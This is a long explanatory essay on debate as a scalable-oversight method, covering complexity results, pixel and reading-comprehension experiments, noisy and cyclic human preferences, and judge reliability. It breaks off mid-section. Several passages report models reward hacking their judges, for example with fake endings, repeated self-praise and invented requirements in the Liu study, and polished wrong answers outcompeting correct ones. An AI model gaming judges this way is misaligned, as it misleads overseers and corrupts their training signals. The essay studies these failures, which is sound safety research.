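Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to work out how much an opposing model could widen the range of questions a judge can settle. They replaced the human judge with a procedure, H, that has to finish in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The models advising H have unlimited computing power.

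Without help, the judge can settle only questions they can work out directly, such as whether the lines of a payslip add up. Computer scientists call this class of problems P.

With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. An example is whether any rota covers every shift without giving anyone more than 40 hours. Finding such a rota may take an enormous search, but the adviser can simply show one. This class is NP. In symbols, the answer to question q is yes if

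∃x H(q, x),

which means that there is some x, here a rota, that the judge accepts. If no such rota exists, the adviser has nothing comparable to show.

Now suppose the question is whether the cheapest possible rota costs exactly $10,000. The helper shows a rota at that price, and the devil's advocate wins if it can show a cheaper one. The judge only has to check the rotas and compare their costs. The answer is yes if

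∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that the helper has a move x that the judge accepts whatever reply y the devil's advocate makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and computer scientists generally believe that each addition brings in new problems. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

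Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a long calculation with one simple check. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose the helper claims 26. It has to split that total between the two halves of the range. It might claim 15 primes from 1 to 50, which is correct, and 11 from 51 to 100, where there are 10. The devil's advocate points to the second half, and the helper has to split that claim the same way. After about seven splits, the helper is left claiming that a single number is prime, perhaps 91. The judge works out that 91 is 7 × 13 and rules against the helper. The same method settles a count up to a billion in about 30 splits.

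The debate can be this short because it follows only one line of argument. If there are ten possible replies at each of six turns, there are a million possible debates, and the judge reads one. That debate can represent the rest only if both models always choose their best reply, which is called optimal play in the result. If the devil's advocate points to the wrong half of the primes, the helper can defend a true claim and its false total goes unrefuted.

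The theorem also assumes an ideal judge. H never makes a mistake, and the proof allows a different H for each problem, whereas the owner of the firm brings the same knowledge and biases to every dispute. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". They argue that once judges are good enough, debate would be limited mainly by the models' ability, but they leave open whether people are good enough.

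### Six pixels

The experiment used small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few of the pixels that make up each digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six randomly chosen pixels, and 48.2% of the time when it saw four.

In the debate, two players could see the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit named in advance. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge then chose the digit that fitted better. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

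Under these rules, the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, which made its job easier. But Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded, which made the honest player's job harder. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit, the judge chose among all ten, and any wrong choice was a win for the liar. Accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This version is the fairer comparison with random pixels, and its gain over them is at most about half as large as under the first rules.

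Nobody ran a version in which a single player chose all the pixels, so the experiment can't separate the value of an opponent from that of well-chosen evidence. Also, neither player could invent a pixel. The owner is in a similar position to the judge when she runs the program on a shift the devil's advocate named, but not when the models disagree about what a contract means. The players also used a search algorithm with direct access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether training would produce good debaters.

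With random pixels, the judge confused many different digits, but in the debates most of the successful lies involved 8s and 9s. A liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player could not point to the gap where an 8 would have had a line.

### Two answers and no opponent

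In a preliminary run for their August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues found that letting a judge compare two answers was not enough without a critic. They showed the judge two solutions to the same mathematics problem, from separate attempts by the same model, hoping that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. The solution the judge chose earned 1 and the other earned 0. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The judge was much harder to exploit when it had a critic.

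The forced choice may explain part of this. Suppose the model solves 70% of problems. If its two attempts were independent, both would be right in 49% of pairs and both wrong in 9%. In those 58% of pairs, the judge would have to choose on some ground other than correctness, such as a confident tone. The true share would be higher, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A judge who sees one solution at a time can give two correct solutions the same reward, in which case the reward does not favour the more confident one.

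A more accurate judge does not remove the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large model's choices as correct and trained smaller models to imitate them. A small judge that answered immediately matched the large model on 90.0% of pairs, while one that reasoned first matched it on 94.8%. The researchers then used each judge to train a small language model, rewarding each output by the share of the model's other attempts it beat.

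The model trained with the quick judge learned to exploit that judge, and the large model rated its outputs as poor. The model trained with the reasoning judge scored very well, even with judges that weren't used in its training. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared this model's outputs with those of other models, it scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests. OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 92.4% and 86.8%.

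It got these scores by misleading the judges. Its outputs contained false signs that the text had ended, followed by repeated praise for the answer. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that only its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and marked the other answer down for missing them. The researchers found similar tricks when the judge scored one answer at a time, so the problem isn't specific to comparison, but comparing answers didn't prevent it. Comparison also made training take about six times as long, because the judge had to compare so many pairs.

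In both experiments the judge saw a rival answer, but it came from a separate attempt and could not respond to the answer beside it. A devil's advocate could have pointed out that the user never asked for the extra requirements, and the judge could have confirmed this by rereading the request. Liu and colleagues did not test whether that would have worked.

Comparing answers makes human opinions easier to collect and somewhat more consistent. But RLHF already has that benefit, and the attack form gets little of it because the judge sees only one answer. The proposal therefore depends on what the opponent tells the judge.

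## What must be true of the human's choices for training to favour correct answers?

The helper learns only from the human judge's verdict, however good the devil's advocate's criticism is. Training favours correct answers if they win more often than wrong ones. This differs from the judge being accurate, because the helper can learn almost nothing from a judge who is usually right and learn well from one who is usually wrong.

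### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Suppose the helper's payroll program is correct with probability p. A correct program wins with probability a, and a wrong one with probability b. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the helper's expected reward is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b).

The helper gains a − b by writing a correct program instead of a wrong one, so training on the human's verdicts favours correct programs only if a − b is positive. If it is zero, training favours neither, and if it is negative, training favours wrong programs.

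Now let p be 0.8 and compare a strict judge, who rejects most programs, with a lenient one, who accepts most.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that win (a) | 30% | 90% |
| Wrong programs that win (b) | 5% | 88% |
| Verdicts that are right | 43% | 74.4% |
| Incentive to be right (a − b) | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The strict judge is right less than half the time because she rejects most of the correct programs. But she rejects wrong programs even more often, so the helper's incentive to be right is 12.5 times as large as under the lenient judge. The lenient judge looks accurate mainly because most of the helper's programs are correct. If she accepted every program, she would be right 80% of the time and the incentive would be zero.

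The incentive also affects how much judging the training needs. For the gap between correct and wrong programs to reach twice its standard error, the strict judge would need to give about 17 verdicts on each kind of program, and the lenient judge about 2,000.

Statisticians call a − b Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how it steers reinforcement learning when the source of reward makes mistakes. In their simplest model, answers are either right or wrong, and the algorithm compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. If x is the share of wrong answers, training changes it at the rate

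dx/dt = −η (J / σ) x²(1 − x)²,

where η is the learning speed and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Noise that leaves J positive affects how long training takes but not where it ends up. With the strict judge, the helper would start out improving about nine times as fast as with the lenient one.

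Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. The model improved when J was above zero and got worse when J was below zero.

For similar reasons, Kenton and colleagues tracked their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and it always has the same sign as J. The strict judge scores 0.23 and the lenient judge 0.03. A helper can improve while its judge gets worse, as in one debate-training run where the helper's accuracy kept rising while the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

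### A wrong answer that wins too often

The probabilities a and b are averages, but training acts on individual programs. Suppose a few of the helper's wrong programs underpay some night shifts but come with clear documentation and a convincing set of tests, and the strict judge accepts 40% of them. She accepts only 30% of correct programs, so these polished wrong programs get more reward on average than correct ones.

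Rad and colleagues compare this kind of training to natural selection. In a simple version of that idea, 80% of programs are correct at the start, 19% contain ordinary errors that win 5% of the time, and 1% contain polished errors. Each training step multiplies each kind's share by e^w, where w is its win rate, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Steps | Correct | Ordinary errors | Polished errors | Average reward |
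|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.25 |
| 11 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0.30 |
| 22 | 90% | under 1% | 10% | 0.31 |
| 44 | 50% | under 1% | 50% | 0.35 |
| 66 | 10% | under 1% | 90% | 0.39 |

At first, training works well because it removes the ordinary errors. Then the polished errors spread, and accuracy collapses while the reward keeps rising. At the start, a − b is 0.23, which would reassure a developer who measured it, but by the end it is −0.10. This does not contradict Rad and colleagues' result, because their model gives every wrong answer the same chance of winning.

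Averages over tasks can hide the same problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on ordinary, incomplete software tests, which pass some faulty programs. On average, the tests still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and wrong answers did not increase in any of the three families of runs. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on particular tasks.

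Training therefore needs a stronger condition than a positive average. Let W(x, c) be the probability that the judge accepts answer x after reading criticism c. The devil's advocate looks for the criticism that makes this as low as possible, and the helper looks for the answer that holds up best. Correct answers come out ahead if

max over correct x of min over c of W(x, c) > max over wrong x of min over c of W(x, c).

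Training favours correct answers only if the helper's best correct answer wins more often than the most persuasive wrong answer it can find, when both face the strongest attack. Suppose the wrong answer starts with a win rate of 40% and the correct one with 30%. A good devil's advocate can expose the error and cut the wrong answer's win rate to, say, 10%. But a misleading attack on the correct answer could cut its win rate to 5%, and training would again favour the wrong one.

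*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) approximated this contest by generating many answers and many criticisms of each, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. One problem asked for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The helper guessed a formula that fitted the single example in the question.

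In one criticism, the right answer for N = 2 and M = 1 was calculated as 6, which matched the formula's result, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger criticism, the right answer for the same input was calculated as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

Both criticisms had the arithmetic wrong. The tree is a line of three points, and the walker starts in the middle. It reaches one end in one step and needs four more on average to reach the other, so the right answer is 5. The program was wrong, and the stronger criticism led to the right verdict, but the judge cannot have confirmed that criticism's calculation.

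On another problem, the helper's program used a search that could miss the cheapest combination of machines. The strongest criticism identified this weakness, but the program gave the right answer on every example in the criticism. If no available criticism can show that an answer is wrong, the verdict depends on whether the judge believes an unproved objection, and a judge who does might also believe one about a correct program.

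### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose the judge means to give one verdict but gives the opposite by accident with probability ε. A correct answer then wins with probability (1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a), and a wrong one with probability (1 − ε)b + ε(1 − b). The difference is

(1 − 2ε)(a − b).

If the human picks the wrong winner 20% of the time, 60% of the incentive to answer correctly remains. Training is slower, but it still favours correct answers unless she picks wrongly at least half the time.

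A systematic mistake depends on some feature of the answer, such as its length, fluency or confidence. Suppose extra documentation raises a program's chance of winning by 0.10, whether or not the program is correct. This leaves a − b unchanged. But with the strict judge, raising the chance of a correct program from 80% to 90% increases the helper's chance of winning by only 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Padding the documentation increases it by four times as much and is probably easier to learn.

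Kenton and colleagues found evidence that exploiting a judge is easier. They trained one model with rewards from a judge, without a devil's advocate, and another with rewards for matching the known answer. When they cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the model trained on known answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap in reward was much smaller for the model trained with the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick the helper learns on a few tasks may therefore work on all of them.

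Random mistakes in human choices can also become systematic mistakes in a reward model trained on those choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) took a public set of human preferences, randomly swapped the winner and loser in some pairs, and trained reward models on the result. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16. With half the labels swapped, the labels carried no information about quality. The reward model still ranked answers, but it relied more on length, and the correlation rose to 0.39.

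The usual check, accuracy on pairs, would have caught little of this damage. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for winners and losers halved when Wu swapped about 16% of labels, or about 33% for a larger model. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left most of the signal intact, but swapping the 30% with the closest contests, where people are most likely to make mistakes, nearly destroyed it.

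In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied non-random mistakes by having small models choose between a larger model's answers. Training the larger model on these choices with DPO improved it little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. The same training worked when the choices were always right.

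A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented over-optimisation but also stopped the model from unlearning its existing errors. Ye and colleagues did better by using the choices to replace poor examples in the training data and then retraining the model on the result. This method also beat DPO when hurried people made the choices. Imperfect judgements can therefore still be useful if the developer does not optimise against them directly.

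### How reliable are human choices?

People do not always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If random slips were the only cause of the inconsistency, a slip rate of 20% would explain the 68%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. As calculated above, slips at that rate would reduce the helper's incentive to be right by 40%, but training could still favour correct answers.

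Agreement between different people varies widely. It was nearly 80% in *TaP* (2025), which gives 60 to 75% for comparison. When people compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), their answers matched exactly in 44% of cases, but they chose opposite winners in only 10%. In most of the other disagreements, one person saw a tie where another saw a winner. Low agreement may therefore mean only that the options were close.

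Some errors follow a pattern. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in another. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harmfulness rating of 100 to a request for help making a nuclear reactor dangerous, and 0 to a reworded version.

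The less consistent raters also gave lower ratings for harm, by about 13 points on average. A developer therefore cannot count on more raters to correct the error, as they largely would if the inconsistencies were random. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that removing them produces a better model, and nobody has tested whether it does.

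Plain mistakes are also common. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked a widely used set of human choices against eight strong reward models. For about a quarter of the choices, at most three of the eight models agreed with the person. The reward models may share errors, so the researchers asked three new annotators to review a sample. Of the cases where the annotators and all eight models rejected the original choice, 64% were clear mislabelling. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original annotator preferred the answer that suggested board games again.

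Asking people to explain their choices may not reveal such mistakes. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected when asking for the justification. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet. In a debate, the owner of the firm could likewise give a sensible reason for her verdict even if she had not reached it by that reasoning.

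None of these figures gives a − b. A judge who contradicts herself a third of the time may still reward correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### Choices that go in a circle

Even when each person is consistent, a group's combined choices can fit no ranking. Suppose 40% of judges rank three payroll programs in the order A, B, C. Another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. The table shows how often the program in each row beats the one in each column.

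| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65% | 40% |
| B | 35% | – | 75% |
| C | 60% | 25% | – |

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no reward function can represent judges' choices if most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

A developer who fits a reward model anyway will get a ranking, but it depends on which pairs people compared. If they compared all three pairs equally often, B gets the highest score because it wins the most comparisons. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) shows that leaving out a pair can change the result. In this example, A comes top if nobody compared A with C, and C comes top if nobody compared B with C.

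An alternative is to drop the scores and treat the win rates as payoffs in a game. Each of two models picks a program, or a mixture of programs, and tries to be the one that judges prefer. The solution is the mixture π that does best against the opponent most likely to beat it:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

Swamy and colleagues call this the minimax winner. It is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither model can do better by changing only its own choice. In the example, it produces A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Each program wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture, so no rival has an advantage. If the human's choices do fit a ranking, the solution is to produce the top-ranked answer every time.

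Swamy and colleagues proved that a single model can approach this solution by competing with itself. It writes several answers to each task, and each answer's reward is the share of the others it beats. But a model that only learns to beat the current favourite may cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Many methods therefore guarantee a good result only for the average of all the models produced during training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, designed a method whose final model approaches the equilibrium, at least in the simplified setting they could analyse. They add that the equilibrium mixture shifts gradually as the population of judges changes, while the answer that a reward model scores highest can change abruptly.

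The solution is different if one model has to commit first. Pásztor and colleagues study this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader gives an answer and a follower replies after seeing it. This resembles a debate in which the devil's advocate reads the helper's program before offering a rival. Some program beats whatever the helper writes, but A does best against its strongest rival, winning 40% of the time, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. The helper therefore always writes A.

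From the same choices, a reward model selects B, the Nash solution is a mixture, and the Stackelberg solution is A. If A is the only program that pays every shift correctly, the Stackelberg solution looks best, but only by luck, because it would be B if the 40% and 35% groups swapped sizes. These methods combine people's choices differently, but none can add information about correctness that the choices don't contain.

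### What a choice leaves out

In the rival-answer form, let c be the probability that the judge picks the correct program when exactly one is correct. If she chooses at random when both are correct or both are wrong, the helper's incentive to be right works out at

c − ½,

however good the rival is. A judge who picks the correct program 75% of the time therefore gives the same incentive as the strict judge in the attack form. But when both programs are correct or both are wrong, one of them still wins, and training reinforces whatever swayed her.

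The attack form lets the judge reject a bad program, but this only partly solves the problem. If four wrong programs for the same task receive rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, training still makes the last one more likely, because its reward is above the average. When the helper solves 80% of tasks and its attempts are independent, all four attempts are correct 41% of the time, and any difference in their rewards reflects something other than correctness. On a hard task that it solves 5% of the time, all four are wrong 81% of the time. If the helper never writes a correct program, even a perfect judge cannot teach it to, because this kind of training only reinforces what the model already produces.

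The original data recorded a preferred answer in every pair, but when Yeh and colleagues' annotators reviewed those choices, they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". They often judged both answers bad when the request concerned something harmful. Among the pairs that most annotators judged "both are bad", both answers contained harmful suggestions in 39% of cases, and both were false or irrelevant in 36%.

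### The assumptions and how to test them

1. Correct answers win more often than wrong ones. Developers can have the judge decide tasks with known answers and measure a and b separately for each type of task. The assumption fails wherever a − b is zero or negative, even if the overall average is positive.

2. No wrong answer that the helper can find beats the best correct one. Developers can generate more and more answers to each task and keep the one the judge likes best. If the win rate rises while accuracy falls, the assumption has failed. Arcadia Alignment saw this on ten programming problems when the judge had no criticism to read.

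3. The devil's advocate can recognise errors that the judge misses. Both can label the same answers as correct or wrong, and the devil's advocate should do better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), criticism helped only when this was so.

4. The judge checks criticism instead of taking the devil's advocate's word for it, which the same paper found to be necessary. Developers can show her invented criticisms of correct answers. If these win, she is not checking.

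5. The judge's mistakes do not follow a pattern that the models can exploit. Developers can make an answer longer or more confident without changing its substance, or reverse the order of two answers, and see whether the verdict changes. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the model Claude Opus 4.8 kept to its choice only 72 to 76% of the time when the order of two research ideas was reversed and the question was about their clarity or significance.

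6. The judge would make the same choice again. She can repeat some comparisons a few days later, including reworded versions. Close contests deserve the most attention, because errors there do the most damage.

7. The choices fit a single ranking. The same people can compare all three pairs in a set of three answers. Circles in one person's choices suggest that she changes her criteria from pair to pair, while circles that appear only in the majority's choices suggest that people want different things.

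8. At least one of the helper's attempts is correct. On tasks with known answers, developers can count how often every attempt is wrong. On other tasks, they can let the judge reject all of them.

9. The other assumptions remain true as the models change. Developers need to repeat the tests throughout training on newly written answers and criticisms.

10. The judge does as well on tasks without known answers as on the tasks used for testing. Specialists can spend days on a random sample of real cases and compare their conclusions with her verdicts. An owner who reliably spots errors in adding up hours may still misread an employment contract.

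## Do judges choose correctly after hearing both sides?

Researchers can test a judge by having two sides argue over a question with a known answer and counting how often she picks the right answer. Most of these experiments use the rival-answer form, in which one side must defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The arguers don't learn from her verdicts, so the results measure only how well she judges. In some experiments the arguments made no difference to accuracy, and in one they raised it by 28 percentage points. Much of the difference between experiments seems to come from what the judges could see for themselves.

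### Readers with the story in front of them

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested people on science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They paid experienced writers to defend either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one, with a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers.

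The workers could always open the story, and sometimes they also had the quotations, or both the quotations and the arguments. They did best with the quotations but no arguments, and worst with the story alone. In a later survey, a quarter of them said they mistrusted the arguments, which is reasonable when half the arguments defend a wrong answer.

The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a counter-argument against each side and gave 16 of their best judges up to five minutes per decision. When the judges had only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and declined to answer the rest. When they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time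 and wrong 20.7%. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Stronger incentives to abstain made the judges more cautious, but the arguments still had no reliable effect.

One question shows why judging was difficult. It asked about the main concern of an alien ship, and the right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters, whom the story never mentions. The writer defending it still called the honest argument deceptive and said that "context clues" pointed to bounty hunters. A judge in a hurry had to choose between two confident writers who accused each other of making things up.

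### Judges who cannot read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read the story and could show the judge short passages, which the software verified as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered her score.

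The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which an adviser defended the wrong answer half the time and had twice as much space per turn as each debater. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. But with GPT-4 as debater and adviser, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at deceiving or arguing, or that their prompts had not brought out its ability.

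In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved debates between models by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments, again using certified quotations, and the judges could not see the story.

| | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
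| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the whole story answer about 89% of questions this hard correctly, and the human judges came close to that without reading it.

Hiding the story favours debate because the judge then lacks facts that the debaters can supply. A certified quotation cannot be false, so each one adds to what she knows, like the pixels in Irving and colleagues' image game. Part of the gain over unaided judging therefore comes from seeing the right passage, which a good search tool might also provide. The arguments did not help Parrish's workers, who already had the story and the quotations.

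The comparison with consultancy removes some of this advantage, since a lone adviser can quote the story too. But the adviser won't quote the passage that refutes its own answer. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors in their human consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can supply that evidence, and in both studies human judges were ten percentage points more accurate when there was an opponent. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is harsh on consultancy, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, while a model trained by RLHF may be right more often than that.

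In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge in Khan's experiment believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. Combined with the judge's 54% accuracy, this implies that it accepted about 94% of advisers who were right and 86% of those who were wrong. Its gullibility with one adviser may therefore explain a large part of the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy.

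Unlike these judges, who couldn't see the whole story, the owner of the payroll firm has all the code. Her difficulty is understanding it, and experiments with hidden stories provide little evidence about that.

### People who already have an opinion

People often come to real disputes with firm beliefs, unlike judges who have never read the story being debated and have no stake in how it ends. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both cited reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds. In the comparison case, a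 single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | One adviser: before | One adviser: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over a single adviser was clear only for the mainstream judges, and came largely from judges keeping answers that were already right. These judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with a debate. Debate was no better than a single adviser at correcting people who were confidently wrong. A third of them changed their minds after a debate and 42% after hearing one adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

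In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no hidden text. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know about. For example, a judge who believed that supersonic airliners never existed had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half the judges started with a false belief of this kind. Each judged a single debate, in which both sides spoke three times in at most 100 words.

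Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The improvement after debate is better supported than the advantage over a single adviser.

The result is also modest for anyone who wants to train a model on such verdicts. In the rival-answer form, the helper's incentive to be right equals the judge's accuracy minus one half. That is about 0.08 here, compared with 0.20 for the COVID-19 claims and 0.38 for Khan's human judges.

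People judging AI systems also know that these systems are usually right, which can mislead them. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. The model was right 75% of the time on its own, but the people using it were right only 69% of the time. Those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have helped, but the judges would have done at least as well by copying the model.

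In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer and then did their own research online. Half also received a list of questions, written by the model, that they could research to check its answer. The list did not help, and both groups became more confident in the model's answer after doing research, even when it was wrong.

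Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had scored higher than both the chatbot alone and unaided people. They found that part of this success could be explained by people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model otherwise. People who do this improve their score without catching any of the model's errors on questions they can't answer themselves. If the payroll owner worked this way, she would overrule the helper on rules she knew and accept everything it said about the rules she didn't know, where she needs the devil's advocate.

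### Honest and deceptive chess advisers

Researchers have suggested chess as a test because a weak player can't check a strong player's advice by looking it up. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed training one set of chess programs to help a player win and another to make the player lose by giving plausible bad advice. The player would not know which kind was advising. They also suggested letting a friendly and a hostile adviser argue in front of the player, which is close to Christiano's game with two advisers.

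Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, tried a version with human advisers. A player rated around 800 or 900 faced a chess program that was probably 400 points stronger. Three players rated around 1500 or 1600 advised him, one honestly and two trying to make him lose. The player won, but afterwards he thought one of the deceivers was 70% likely to be the honest adviser.

He had paid more attention to whether each suggested move looked good than to who had suggested it. The deceiver he trusted had given mostly good advice, planning to betray him later, but the program played so badly that the chance never came. At one point this adviser invented a danger to the player's queen to steer him away from what seemed the best move, but the danger turned out to be real. Late in the game, the honest adviser recommended giving up material for a winning position, and everyone rejected the idea because it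 looked like a trick.

In a second game, by contrast, the player chose badly. He was new to chess, his advisers were rated about 1900, and he was running short of time. He made a capture that the honest adviser called a horrible blunder, then lost his queen and the game. The advisers had found that they could no longer discuss specific moves with him more than a step or two ahead, so they fell back on general principles, which both sides could argue equally well.

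Two games prove little, particularly as neither player faced the same opponent without advice. The training scheme also gives the judge better odds than these games did, with their two deceivers and one honest adviser. Still, the first game shows that a judge can reach a good decision while trusting the wrong speaker. That is enough for someone who only wants to win at chess, but a training scheme that rewards the speaker the judge trusts would have rewarded the deceiver.

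### Model judges who can see the whole task

Developers usually have a model judge in place of the human, so they also need to know how models judge. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker models judge stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the lone adviser argued for a random side. Debate also beat having the judge answer unaided when the judge could not see the text, but the results of that comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

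A protocol can therefore beat consultancy without being worth using, because a lone adviser may leave the judge worse off than no adviser. The evidence was much the same in October 2026, when Carro and colleagues reported results for model judges on their science questions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be chance. In most settings, the model judges did not improve nearly as much as people did.

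*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026 by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, further examined why debate helps some model judges and not others. The experiment came close to the attack form. A helper solved a problem, a critic responded to the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which ask the solver to infer a rule from patterns on a grid. The critic could agree with the helper, which is an important difference from a devil's advocate.

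### Scoring a judge who accepts too much

The researchers measured the judge with macro-F1 because accuracy flatters a judge who approves of most things. To calculate it, treat "correct" as a label and find two numbers. Precision is the share of the answers the judge called correct that really were. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the judge called correct. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

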